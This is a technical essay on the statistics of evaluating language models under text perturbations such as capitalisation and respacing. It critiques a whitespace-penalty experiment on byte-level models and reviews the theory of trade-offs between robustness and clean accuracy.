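A test uses a limited number of questions, and a model's accuracy would be slightly different on another set of the same kind. The standard error gives the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy p (as a fraction) on n independent questions, it is

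SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With HellaSwag's 10,042 items, the standard error is √(0.545 × 0.455 / 10,042) ≈ 0.50 percentage points at an accuracy of 54.5%, and 0.46 points at 31%. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy, here roughly one point, covers the model's long-run accuracy 95% of the time.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the standard error of the difference between two models' scores as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is 0.65 points when both score near 31%. LlamaByte and the Transformer differ by 0.2 points on perturbed text, which is well within that error.

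That formula treats the two results as independent, but both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. A paired comparison accounts for this. For each question, it subtracts one model's result from the other's, giving 1, 0 or −1, and computes the standard error of those differences. Suppose two models have equal accuracy near 55%, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. The paired standard error is then √(0.20/10,042), or 0.45 points, compared with 0.70 for the unpaired formula. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends pairing in general because it makes a test more sensitive with no drawback. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models.

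The gap is also a paired difference, since the clean and perturbed accuracies come from the same items. Tran gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a test of 1,172 science questions. Replacing words with commonly confused ones, such as "of" with "off", lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.85 points. But about fifty answers changed in each model, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

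If an edit broke 30 of 1,172 answers and repaired 20, the net loss would be ten answers, or 0.85 percentage points. The standard error of that loss is about √50/1,172, or 0.60 points, so a true effect of zero would be quite plausible. McNemar's test, which is standard for this situation, uses only the broken and repaired answers. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) applies it to matched clean and perturbed items.

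Counting every perturbed item as a separate question overstates the sample size. Five perturbed versions of HellaSwag contain about 50,000 items but only 10,042 different questions, and a model that lacks the knowledge to answer one question will probably fail all five versions of it. Questions about the same passage are also related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error. It suggests reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every result.

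### Too close to chance

The ten smaller models all scored between 29.8% and 31.2% under AntSpeak, too close together to rank. Ten equally good models, each taking a separate test of this size, would typically show about the same 1.4-point spread by chance. The spread from chance is probably somewhat smaller here because these models shared one set of questions.

AntSpeak was too hard for Hwang and colleagues' models, but it can separate stronger ones. *Byte Latent Transformer* tested 8-billion-parameter models on it. The Llama 3 model with a tokenizer scored 45.6%, the byte-level model scored 57.9%, and Llama 3.1, which had sixteen times as much training text, scored 61.3%.

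An accuracy of 31% is 13 standard errors above 25%, so the models were not just guessing. But they may have used cues that don't require understanding the altered text. In HellaSwag, one of the three tasks that Pagnoni and colleagues average, the endings stay intact, and Llama 3.2 1B gets 47% of the questions right from the endings alone. If it could read no AntSpeak, it might score 47% on HellaSwag and 25% on each of the other two tasks, for an average of 32%. Since its clean accuracy is 62%, its robustness score would be about 20, the same as the Transformer's.

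Hwang and colleagues followed the protocol of Pagnoni and colleagues, so this could explain why all their AntSpeak results are near 31%. The Transformer's 27.1% under Random Case fits less well, because by the same reasoning it should be higher. A model that can no longer read the perturbed text at all may not score 25%, so testing each model without the question would give a better baseline.

The robustness score becomes especially unreliable when clean accuracy is itself near chance. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) tested five byte-level designs with about 100 million parameters on the same perturbations. Their clean accuracies ranged from 28.6% to 30.3%. The paper reports the plain accuracies and doesn't compute the score, but Hwang and colleagues' formula would give these models between 66 and 74, far above the 42.8 of the best model in H-Net's table. The highest score would go to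 AU-Net, the design with the lowest clean accuracy:

100 × (27.70 − 25) / (28.64 − 25) = 74.

The paper reports an uncertainty of 0.4 points in AU-Net's clean accuracy. Changing that accuracy by up to 0.4 points, with the perturbed accuracy fixed, would put the score anywhere from 67 to 83.

### Does the perturbation keep the right answer?

All these measures assume that the right answer stays the same when the text changes. Tran's *perturber*, a toolkit of 68 named perturbations in 11 families such as padding, formatting and changes to words, helps test this assumption. Each call applies exactly one perturbation. Without shared definitions, "typos" may mean different things in different papers. Two studies that use the toolkit with the same perturbation name, settings and random seed get the same text, except for rewrites by a language model, such as paraphrases, which can vary from call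 to call.

Tran also tested whether the perturbations preserve meaning by having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compare 313 pairs of original and altered text. It rated every pair from the formatting and padding families as having the same meaning, but only 74% of pairs with word-level changes. The average was 67% for perturbations meant to preserve meaning and 15% for a control set meant to change it. Tran separately measured how many characters each edit changed, because a judge would naturally rate nearly identical texts as having the same meaning.

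The test is a useful start, but its pairs came from only six original texts. A low rate is also ambiguous, since the judge may have trouble reading text that a person could read easily. That is how Tran explains the low rate for character changes such as look-alike letters. A high rate can be wrong too. In one published example, a question beginning "What is the capital of France" became one beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge accepted them as the same. Having people check a sample would catch errors like that.

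### Designing a fair comparison

Applying one change at a time shows which one causes the loss. AntSpeak combines capitals with extra spaces, while Uppercase uses capitals alone. The two-stage H-Net lost only 0.3 points under Uppercase and 26.6 under AntSpeak, so nearly all its loss appeared when the spaces were added. The Transformer lost 15.6 points under Uppercase and 23.4 under AntSpeak, so capitals alone caused a loss two-thirds as large as the combined change did. The losses from each change may not add up to the combined loss, because a model that can handle either change alone might fail on both together.

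The order of edits can also matter. Capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", while removing the space first gives "Helloworld".

A developer who trains a model on perturbed text should keep at least one kind of perturbation for testing only. Otherwise a good result may just mean that the model has learned to undo that particular edit. Kalita and Singh found a related problem when using consistency to detect image classifiers' errors. It helped on noisy images, but the benefit did not carry over to kinds of corruption that were missing from training. Hwang and colleagues' test avoids this problem because their models saw no deliberately perturbed text in training. Using a perturbation to choose a model's settings, such as the strength of a penalty, compromises the test in the same way as training on it.

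Developers can compare models at equal clean accuracy by saving copies during training and choosing a pair that match. Models with the same clean accuracy can still differ in robustness. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on a clean set of office tasks for agents, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much under perturbation. However, there were only 25 clean tasks. If each was scored pass or fail, 64% has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so the two models may not have been as evenly matched as they appear.

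The same training recipe produces a slightly different model each time, because the starting parameters and data order are partly random. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this by fine-tuning a model repeatedly, changing only the random seed. Sampling error on its 1,000-item test was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. The paper concludes that the team had been reporting differences too small for its method to detect.

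Fine-tuning on a small data set may be less stable than training a large model from scratch, so that ratio may not apply to H-Net. But Hwang and colleagues report only one run per design, so their scores of 55.9% and 55.5% for two versions of H-Net on clean text can't establish which design is better. Repeating the evaluation doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* used five seeds, which changed the questions and the wording of the perturbations but not the models.

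### An effect that came from spaces

Whitespace tokens can also dominate an average taken over different kinds of token, even when they are rare. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report a clear case from experiments that perturbed language models' internal activity rather than the text.

Researchers sometimes disturb a model's early or late layers and measure how much accuracy falls on two kinds of text. If accuracy falls more on mathematics than on the other text, and this gap is larger for the early layers than for the late ones, they may conclude that the early layers specialize in mathematics. Li and colleagues did this with solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and articles from Wikipedia. They replaced 20% of each affected layer's output with the average output at that position, then tested whether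 the model could predict the token three places beyond the text it had seen.

Let D be the loss of accuracy caused by the disturbance. The effect they measured is

[D(early, maths) − D(early, Wikipedia)] − [D(late, maths) − D(late, Wikipedia)].

A positive value would suggest that the early layers matter more for mathematics. The table gives this value in percentage points for all target tokens, for whitespace tokens alone, and with whitespace removed, in that order.

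| Target tokens | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.5 | +4.3 | +4.2 |
| Whitespace only | +52 | +82 | +72 |
| Without whitespace | −2.5 | −3.3 | −1.3 |

The positive overall effect comes entirely from whitespace, though it looks solid and repeatable because it appears in all three models. For words, numbers and punctuation, the estimates are zero or negative in every model.

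The mathematics text has more whitespace tokens because the tokenizers often encode the space before a number as a separate token, as in "The answer is 9". For Qwen, whitespace makes up 8.1% of the targets in the mathematics text and 2.5% in Wikipedia. Li and colleagues recalculated the effect using the same mix of tokens for both texts. With the mathematics mix, whitespace contributes 0.081 × 51.8 = +4.2 points to Qwen's result and everything else contributes −2.1, for a total of +2.1. With the Wikipedia mix, whitespace contributes +1.3 and the total is −1.2, so the sign of the result depends on the share of whitespace tokens in the text. Llama's result also turned negative with the Wikipedia mix, while Gemma's stayed slightly positive.

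The large whitespace effect arises in a similar way to the correct answers of the program that always picks the third ending. When Li and colleagues disturbed the late layers, the models predicted a single space at 70–91% of positions in the mathematics text, whatever the right token was. That prediction was sometimes right, so their accuracy on whitespace rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%, although they had not become better at mathematics.

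Tests on respaced text could run into the same problem if they measure how well a model predicts each byte. In the AntSpeak version of "She washed the dogs.", 22 of the 39 characters are spaces, so a model that always predicted a space would be right more than half the time without predicting any letter correctly. Reporting accuracy separately for spaces and letters would reveal this.

### A reporting checklist

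1. Give clean and perturbed accuracy for every model, along with any gap or score. A program that always picks the third ending has a gap of zero and a score of 100.
2. Compare models with similar clean accuracy. LlamaByte's score is 17 points higher than the Transformer's mainly because its clean accuracy is lower.
3. Report each perturbation separately. Capital letters account for 87% of the two-stage H-Net's average advantage over the Transformer.
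4. Report whitespace separately from other tokens when scoring token by token. Removing it reversed the result in all three of Li and colleagues' models.
5. State the number of questions and the standard error, and don't rank models on a test where they are all near chance. The spread of the ten AntSpeak results is no larger than luck could produce.
6. Count the answers that each perturbation breaks and repairs. Confusable words changed about fifty answers per model but barely moved the average.
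7. Have people check a sample of the altered items. Tran's automatic judge accepted a "what" question that had become a "why" question.
8. Say which perturbations influenced training or the choice of settings, and test on others. The benefit that Kalita and Singh found on noisy images did not extend to unfamiliar corruptions.
9. Train each design more than once. In the fine-tuning experiment, changing the random seed moved results about twice as much as sampling error did.

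## What happened when a model was penalised for splitting at spaces?

After finding space bias, Bao and colleagues tried two remedies, which they describe in an appendix. One of them, the whitespace penalty, produced the smallest gap between clean and perturbed accuracy in their comparison. They interpret this as trading accuracy on clean text for less sensitivity to noise. But accuracy on perturbed text fell too, so there was no gain in accuracy to offset the loss on clean text.

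### How robust was the student to begin with?

Both remedies start from the Llama 3.2 3B student after its first stage of conversion, when it reads bytes but still writes tokens. On HellaSwag, neither of the two main students was more robust than its teacher, although reading bytes should in theory protect a model from character noise. The table gives accuracies in percent, with perturbed accuracy averaged over the five perturbations.

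| Model | Clean | Perturbed | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, teacher | 73.76 | 54.10 | 59.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, student | 72.90 | 53.29 | 59.06 |
| Qwen3 4B, teacher | 73.64 | 58.22 | 68.29 |
| Qwen3 4B, student | 72.47 | 56.25 | 65.83 |

The Llama student was 0.9 points behind its teacher on clean text and 0.8 points behind on perturbed text, so a remedy had almost no lost robustness to restore. The Qwen student had lost more robustness, but mainly under Random Case and Uppercase (4.7 and 4.5 points), which don't change the spaces. Bao and colleagues report the remedies only for Llama.

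The second stage of conversion did more damage, lowering accuracy on AntSpeak from 57.0% to 45.5% for Qwen and from 48.8% to 38.1% for Llama. Bao and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the boundaries more fragile. The switch from token to byte output could also be responsible, since the model now has to assign a probability to every byte of a strange ending like "D O G S".

### The two remedies

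The first remedy, Trim Data, fine-tunes the student on text with all whitespace removed, so the predictor has to find boundaries from the letters alone.

The second is the whitespace penalty, an extra term in the boundary loss that discourages boundaries at spaces. Bao and colleagues hoped that the model would find "alternative semantic anchor points" instead. They don't give a formula, but a simple version shows what such a penalty is up against. The byte before a space has the label 1, so it adds −ln p to the boundary loss, where p is the predicted boundary probability. Suppose the penalty adds λp at the same byte, where λ is its weight. The loss there is

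−ln p + λp.

If λ is 1 or less, the loss is lowest at p = 1, so the penalty changes nothing in the long run. If λ is above 1, the loss is lowest at p = 1/λ. With λ = 1.5, p is 0.67, which is still above the threshold of 0.5, so the boundary stays. With λ = 4, p is 0.25, and the boundary disappears. In this version, there is almost no visible change until λ passes 2, when the boundaries at spaces all disappear together.

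The penalty also doesn't give the model a better place to split. Away from spaces, the labels still come from the tokenizer, so a new boundary in the middle of "washed" would raise the loss as much as before. A tokenizer might divide "She washed the dogs." into four words and a full stop. Without the boundaries before spaces, the four words become one chunk and the full stop stays separate.

### The results

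The table gives the HellaSwag results for all four models.

| | Student | Whitespace penalty | Trim Data | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 72.90 | 58.50 | 72.57 | 73.76 |
| Perturbed accuracy | 53.29 | 44.05 | 53.25 | 54.10 |
| Gap (Δ) | 19.61 | 14.45 | 19.32 | 19.66 |
| Robustness score | 59.06 | 56.85 | 59.39 | 59.68 |
| Uppercase | 64.83 | 52.10 | 63.70 | 69.12 |
| Random Case | 51.77 | 43.39 | 51.59 | 53.76 |
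| Drop | 52.30 | 44.19 | 54.03 | 52.03 |
| Repeat | 48.74 | 41.29 | 48.19 | 49.05 |
| AntSpeak | 48.78 | 39.26 | 48.76 | 46.62 |

Bao and colleagues emphasise the gap, which the penalty cut from 19.61 to 14.45 points. They describe the resulting boundary predictor as "noise-invariant" and the fall in clean accuracy, from 72.90% to 58.50%, as the trade-off.

The penalised model is less accurate than the ordinary student on clean text and under all five perturbations. Its losses under perturbation range from 7.5 points (Repeat) to 12.7 (Uppercase), far more than sampling error could explain. Its accuracy on clean text is lower than that of the original Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model (63.8%), and lower than the ordinary student's accuracy on uppercase text (64.83%).

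A real trade-off would have a break-even point. If a share q of a model's inputs is perturbed, its expected accuracy is (1 − q)C + qP, where C is clean accuracy and P is perturbed accuracy. The ordinary student's lead over the penalised model is then

14.40(1 − q) + 9.24q = 14.40 − 5.16q

percentage points. It is 14.4 points when all the text is clean and still 9.2 points when all of it is perturbed. There is no mixture for which someone should prefer the penalised model.

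The gap between clean and perturbed accuracy shrank because clean accuracy started further above chance. The ordinary student is 47.90 points above chance on clean text and 28.29 points above it on perturbed text. The penalised model keeps 70% of the first margin and 67% of the second. If it had kept 70% of both, its gap would have been 13.7 points, smaller than the 14.45 that Bao and colleagues measured. So a model that got worse on both kinds of text by the same proportion would also have a narrower gap. The robustness score, which allows for this effect, fell by about two points.

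The results for individual perturbations also fit poorly with the theory behind the penalty. According to Bao and colleagues, AntSpeak does harm because its extra spaces make the predictor split at every character. If the penalty stopped the model from splitting at spaces, the model should have improved most on AntSpeak, or at least lost least. Instead, the penalised model kept only 60% of its above-chance accuracy there, compared with 68–70% under the other four. Either the penalty did not stop the splitting under AntSpeak, or the splitting was not the main problem.

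### Did removing the spaces help?

Trim Data had very little effect. Clean accuracy fell by 0.33 points and average perturbed accuracy by 0.04, both less than the standard error of a single accuracy measurement on this test. The robustness score rose from 59.06 to 59.39, about halfway back to the teacher's 59.68, but only because clean accuracy fell. If clean accuracy had not changed, the score would have fallen to 58.98.

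Accuracy under Drop rose from 52.30% to 54.03%, the only change that stands out. This is about 2.5 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. In five independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one change that large about 7% of the time. However, a gain under Drop is plausible because Drop deletes some of the spaces, and a model trained on text without spaces should handle strings like "thedogs" better. The gain may well be real, but it is small, and a fall of 1.1 points under Uppercase offsets much of it in the average.

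How Bao and colleagues labeled the trimmed text also matters. If they kept the boundaries of the original tokens, the model learned to find words in unspaced text, which is the skill Drop requires. If they ran the tokenizer again on the trimmed text, it would have cut "Shewashedthedogs." into whatever pieces were in its vocabulary, and the model would have learned to copy those instead.

### Fine-tuning on perturbed questions

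Bao and colleagues also fine-tuned the token-based Llama and the byte-level student for ten passes over a perturbed version of HellaSwag's training set. This method changes the examples instead of penalising a particular boundary.

| | Token model, before | Token model, after | Byte-level student, before | Byte-level student, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73.76 | 71.90 | 72.90 | 73.58 |
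| Perturbed accuracy | 54.10 | 57.23 | 53.29 | 58.97 |
| AntSpeak | 46.62 | 46.59 | 48.78 | 56.07 |
| Drop | 52.03 | 59.32 | 52.30 | 58.30 |
| Random Case | 53.76 | 57.61 | 51.77 | 56.40 |
| Repeat | 49.05 | 58.55 | 48.74 | 56.38 |
| Uppercase | 69.12 | 64.10 | 64.83 | 67.68 |

The byte-level student gained 5.7 points on perturbed text and lost nothing on clean text, while the token model gained 3.1 points and lost 1.9 on clean text.

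After this training, the student's gap was 14.61 points, almost the same as the penalised model's 14.45. By that measure alone the two are about equally robust, but the student was about 15 points more accurate on both clean and perturbed text. Its accuracy on perturbed questions (58.97%) was slightly higher than the penalised model's accuracy on clean ones (58.50%).

The comparison between bytes and tokens is less clear. The token model finished ahead under Drop, Random Case and Repeat, and the student's lead in the average depends entirely on AntSpeak. Over the other four perturbations, the token model averages 59.9% and the student 59.7%. Bao and colleagues attribute the token model's failure to improve on AntSpeak to its fixed vocabulary. But Qwen3 4B also has a fixed vocabulary, and without any fine-tuning it scores 59.9% on AntSpeak, more than the byte-level Llama scores after fine-tuning.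 A tokenizer may make spaced-out letters harder to learn, but it doesn't limit a model's score to 47%.

The token model also got five points worse on capitals after training on capitals. That is hard to explain by its vocabulary, and it suggests the training settings suited one model better than the other. Both models used the same learning rate and made ten passes over one data set, which is a lot.

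The training and test sets contained the same five kinds of perturbation, so the gains may come from training on these particular distortions. Bao and colleagues also did not report a control in which the models train on clean HellaSwag for equally long, so some of the improvement could come from learning the task itself, including the typical wording of its machine-written wrong endings. The experiment does show that this student can gain several points on perturbed text without losing accuracy on clean text, at least for the kinds of noise it was trained on.

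### Was the main network ready for the new chunks?

Bao and colleagues suggest that the model did badly on clean text because the penalty may stop it from finding the normal linguistic boundaries it needs for reasoning. Another possibility, which they don't discuss, is that the model's main network had never learned to use the new chunks, whether or not those chunks were any good.

Bao and colleagues freeze the main network while the boundary predictor trains. If they applied the penalty in that step, the predictor changed the chunks while the main network could not adapt to them.

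The damage could be severe because each chunk's vector comes from its last byte, where the encoder learned to reproduce the vector of a single token. If the boundary after "She" disappears, leaving "She washed" as one chunk, the main network gets a vector that closely resembles the one for "washed". Some trace of "She" may remain because the encoder has read it too, but neither the encoder nor the main network has been trained to handle two words in one vector. The output predictions probably suffer too, because at this stage the network predicts one token at a time and a merged chunk covers several.

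Minixhofer and colleagues provide the best outside evidence that a frozen network is this sensitive. During the first stage of their own conversion of OLMo 2 1B, they kept the main network frozen and tested it with different boundaries. One version scored 67.4% on HellaSwag with the tokenizer's exact boundaries, but 41.8% with boundaries from a learned predictor that was right on 96.0% of bytes. A second version, whose predictor could see one byte ahead and was right on 99.2% of bytes, fell from 67.7% to 61.4%.

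Those error rates sound low because most bytes are not near a boundary. At about 4.4 bytes per token, an error rate of 4% means about one wrong byte for every six tokens, and it led to a drop of 25.6 points. An error rate of 0.8% means one wrong byte for every 28 tokens, and it led to a drop of 6.3 points.

The penalised Llama's loss of 14.4 points lies between these two losses. Going by Hwang and colleagues' figures for Llama's tokenizer, boundaries at spaces fall on roughly 16% of the bytes in English text. If the two models were equally sensitive, removing between one in twenty and one in four of the boundaries at spaces would be enough to cause the whole loss. This is a very rough estimate, since the models differ in size and Minixhofer and colleagues' predictor made a different mix of errors. But it means the penalised model may still have split at most spaces, in which case the experiment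 did not test a model without space bias.

Two results from Bao and colleagues support the same conclusion, though only indirectly, because neither test involved a penalty on spaces. The separate boundary network that lowered the student's LAMBADA score by 30.4 points also lowered its HellaSwag accuracy, from 72.9% to 68.2%. The Qwen student scored 71.9% on MMLU with the tokenizer's own boundaries but 66.8% with the boundaries it had learned to predict. In both cases, the student did worse when its boundaries differed from those its main network had trained on. Bao and colleagues interpret the separate network's result differently, as evidence that finding boundaries requires an understanding of the text.

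A model without a boundary predictor can also fail when text is split into unfamiliar units. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) fed text to language models one character per token. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, which had only been pretrained, could not continue the text sensibly. Versions trained further on instructions and answers did much better. The student was built from a base model, so its main network probably had little tolerance for unfamiliar units.

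Performance drops much less if a network trains on unusual boundaries. Hwang and colleagues trained an H-Net from the start on chunks cut after every sixth byte, and it averaged only 1.8 points less than the same design cut at spaces. Minixhofer and colleagues came closer to testing the penalty by merging neighbouring tokens into longer chunks and training the whole converted model on the result. Most common English tokens are whole words, so many of these mergers must have removed a boundary at a space. Performance declined smoothly as the chunks grew longer. Merging the most frequent pairs of tokens worked better than merging the most predictable ones, and Minixhofer and colleagues suspect this is because it stays closest to what the original model had learned.

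The frozen-network explanation holds only if the main network could not adapt while Bao and colleagues applied the penalty, either because it was frozen or because it saw too little text. Otherwise, their explanation becomes more likely. A longer experiment could help distinguish the two. Training the main network on the new chunks should recover most of the lost accuracy if the network was merely unprepared for them, but much of the loss should remain if the model needs boundaries at spaces to reason.

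### What the experiment leaves out

The most serious omissions are the penalty's formula and weight. In the simple version above, a weight of 1.5 leaves every boundary in place and a weight of 4 removes every boundary at a space, so a result from one unknown weight is little evidence about penalties in general. It is also unclear which byte the penalty applies to. The student's boundaries fall on the letter before a space, so a penalty on the space itself would discourage a boundary that the student seldom places.

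Bao and colleagues don't report where the penalised model put its boundaries either. Counting where they fall would show whether the model stopped splitting at spaces, split somewhere else, or just made longer chunks. Haltiuk (2026), in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, proposes a suitable measure, 1 − F1, where F1 combines the share of predicted boundaries that match the reference with the share of reference boundaries that the model finds. The measure is 0 when two models split a text identically and 1 when they have no boundary in common. A predictor that missed a quarter of the boundaries at spaces and made no other errors would score about 0.10 against the tokenizer.

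All the results for the two remedies come from HellaSwag, apparently from one training run each. Another run wouldn't turn a 14-point loss into a gain, but it could easily erase Trim Data's improvement under Drop. The penalty might look even worse on other benchmarks, since the separate boundary network did far more harm on LAMBADA than on HellaSwag. That gap probably arises because a model can often recognise the best of four endings even when it has lost too much detail to produce an exact word.

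Nobody has yet published the decisive experiment, which is to change the boundaries and then retrain the model to work with them. Haltiuk's August 2026 paper proposes one. It would start from a model converted by Minixhofer and colleagues' method. This model outputs a joint probability for the next byte and whether a chunk ends there, so summing over the two boundary options gives a prediction for the byte alone. The original model's byte predictions would be the training target, to preserve what the model knows, while both of its boundary predictors (one for reading and one for writing) learn to split the text differently. Haltiuk expects this to be difficult because moving the boundaries changes the main network's input.

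## Must robustness cost clean accuracy?

The experiments on the converted Llama don't show that a model has to give up clean accuracy to become robust. The whitespace penalty lowered accuracy on both clean and perturbed text, while fine-tuning on noisy questions raised accuracy on perturbed text without lowering it on clean text. In some cases, though, no training method can avoid losing clean accuracy. Whether the loss is avoidable depends on how much the cue reveals about the answer that the rest of the text doesn't.

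### When ignoring a cue pays

The film reviews with two features are an example. A classifier that follows letter case is 95% accurate on clean reviews and 50% accurate when a coin toss sets the case, while one that uses only the content feature is 80% accurate on both. Ignoring letter case therefore lowers accuracy by 15 points on clean reviews and raises it by 30 points on perturbed ones.

Suppose someone perturbs a share q of the reviews. The model that follows the case is then right on

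0.95(1 − q) + 0.50q = 0.95 − 0.45q

of them. This is less than 0.80 when q is above one third, and only then does ignoring the case pay. Against an adversary who always picks the misleading case, the break-even point is about 16%, because the model that follows the case then gets every perturbed review wrong.

All this assumes that the model applies one rule to every review. A model that can detect when the letter case has been perturbed can use the content in those reviews and the case in the rest. It then scores 95% on clean reviews and 80% on perturbed ones. If a third of the reviews are perturbed, its overall accuracy is 90%, ten points higher than with either fixed rule.

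Some perturbations, like mixed case ("sHe WaShEd") and AntSpeak's spaced-out letters, are easy to detect because they hardly ever occur in normal text. But randomly putting a whole review in capitals or lower case can't be detected, because clean reviews come in both forms.

A model can work out a cue's current meaning from a large batch of unlabelled reviews, though not from a single review. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) derives how to do this using a second feature whose reliability hasn't changed. The two features must be independent given the label, as they are here. If the case has reliability r, it agrees with the content feature in a share 0.2 + 0.6r of the reviews, which is 77% in clean reviews and 50% after the coin tosses. A model that finds 23% agreement can infer that r is 5%, so the case now usually indicates the wrong label and the model should reverse how it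 uses the cue.

A model that understands the content better also loses less clean accuracy by ignoring the case. If the content feature were right 90% of the time, the loss on clean reviews would be 5 points. At 95% or above there would be no loss, because the most accurate rule would then follow the content whenever content and case disagree.

### The cost in bits

Accuracy doesn't measure all of a cue's value, because a cue can make a model more confident without changing its answer. Language models minimise logarithmic loss in training, and this loss, the surprisal (−log₂ P) of the right answer, also reflects the change in confidence.

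Let Y be the label, W the cue and C the content. The lowest average loss that any model can reach from the content alone is the conditional entropy H(Y|C), and with both features it is H(Y|C,W). The least that a model can lose by ignoring the cue is therefore

H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,W) = I(Y;W|C).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the cue reveals about the label to someone who already knows the content. For the film reviews, the calculation goes like this:

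```
Content only:    wrong in 20% of reviews            0.722 bits

Both features:   agree in 77%, wrong in 1 of 77     0.100 bits
                 disagree in 23%, cue wrong
                 in 4 of 23                         0.667 bits
                 average                            0.230 bits

Cost of ignoring the cue:  0.722 − 0.230  =         0.49 bits
```

*Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves that the equality holds when an optimal predictor gains any feature. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) show that the link is unique to logarithmic loss when the label has more than two values, assuming only that processing information can't make it more useful.

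If the content feature were right 99% of the time, ignoring the case would not reduce accuracy and would lose only 0.04 bits of information about the label. The loss is zero when the cue adds no information about the label beyond what the content provides.

A model that relies on the cue does badly when the cue fails. After the coin tosses, the model that uses both features has an average loss of 1.67 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would get by predicting 50% for every review, because it is often confidently wrong. The break-even point for loss is 34%, almost the same as for accuracy.

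Some methods go further and require answers to be statistically independent of the cue, which lowers clean accuracy much more. The answers of the model that uses only the content still match the case in 77% of clean reviews, because both follow the sentiment. A model whose answers had no correlation with the case could be right on at most 54% of these reviews. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) works out which combinations of accuracy and invariance any representation can reach.

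### An unavoidable trade-off

Most theory on this question concerns images and an adversary who may change each pixel slightly. It uses worst-case accuracy (usually called robust accuracy in the papers), the share of inputs that a model gets right under every allowed change. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides the worst-case error into the error on clean inputs and a "boundary error" from inputs that the model gets right until the adversary changes them. If an adversary controls the letter case of the film reviews, the model that follows case has a clean error of 5% and a boundary error of 95%, and the model that ignores case has a clean error of 20% and a boundary error of 0%.

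*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known proof of a trade-off. Its artificial data has one robust feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability p, for example 95%. The data also has many weak features, each of which is random noise with variance 1 and a mean of +η or −η, depending on the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 moves the average equally far to the wrong side, so a model that relies on it is wrong 99.9% of the time.

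Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a worst-case accuracy of at most

δ × p/(1 − p)

if the adversary can shift each feature by 2η or more. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 96% accurate on clean inputs can reach at most 76% in the worst case, and one that is 99% accurate can reach at most 19%.

The proof works because the adversary can make a typical input look exactly like an exception from the other class. The sturdy feature is wrong in 5% of clean inputs, and only the weak features give the right label for these exceptions. A classifier that errs on 1% of all inputs can err on at most a fifth of them. When the adversary shifts the weak features of a typical positive input to the negative side, the result is indistinguishable from a negative exception, so the classifier labels it negative at least four times out of five. At most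 a fifth of the typical inputs, or 19% of all inputs, are still classified correctly, and more training data can't raise this limit.

The argument holds only if fragile features add information and an adversary can imitate the other class without leaving a trace. Spacing could meet both conditions. Suppose the task is to guess an author's age, and older writers more often type two spaces after a full stop. The spaces may give information about age that the words don't, and anyone can add or remove them unnoticed. AntSpeak doesn't meet the second condition, because its output doesn't look like ordinary text of any class.

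Results from 2019 and 2020 show that the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy does not hold in every case. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a review from October 2026, still presents it as a fundamental limit on robustness methods.

### Too little data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove that training on perturbed examples can lower clean accuracy even when the perturbations never change the right answer and one of the available models is perfect on both clean and perturbed inputs. This can happen when there are too few examples to identify that model.

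Their illustration is a linear model with more weights than the data can determine, trained by a method that picks the smallest weights that fit. Suppose the right answer equals the first feature, the second feature is irrelevant, and neither varies in the original training data. The method gives both a weight of 0. Then someone adds an example in which both features are 1, correctly labeled 1. The smallest weights that fit are now 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is closer to the correct value of 1, but the irrelevant feature now affects the output. If the first feature has a variance of 1 in ordinary inputs and the second has a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. With enough varied examples to determine both weights, the error would be zero.

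The evidence from real images is mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues used adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging allowed change to each training image and trains on the result. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this lowered clean accuracy by less as they added labeled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, and hurt it when there were many. The two findings could both be right, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, in a simple setting with weak perturbations, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then disappears.

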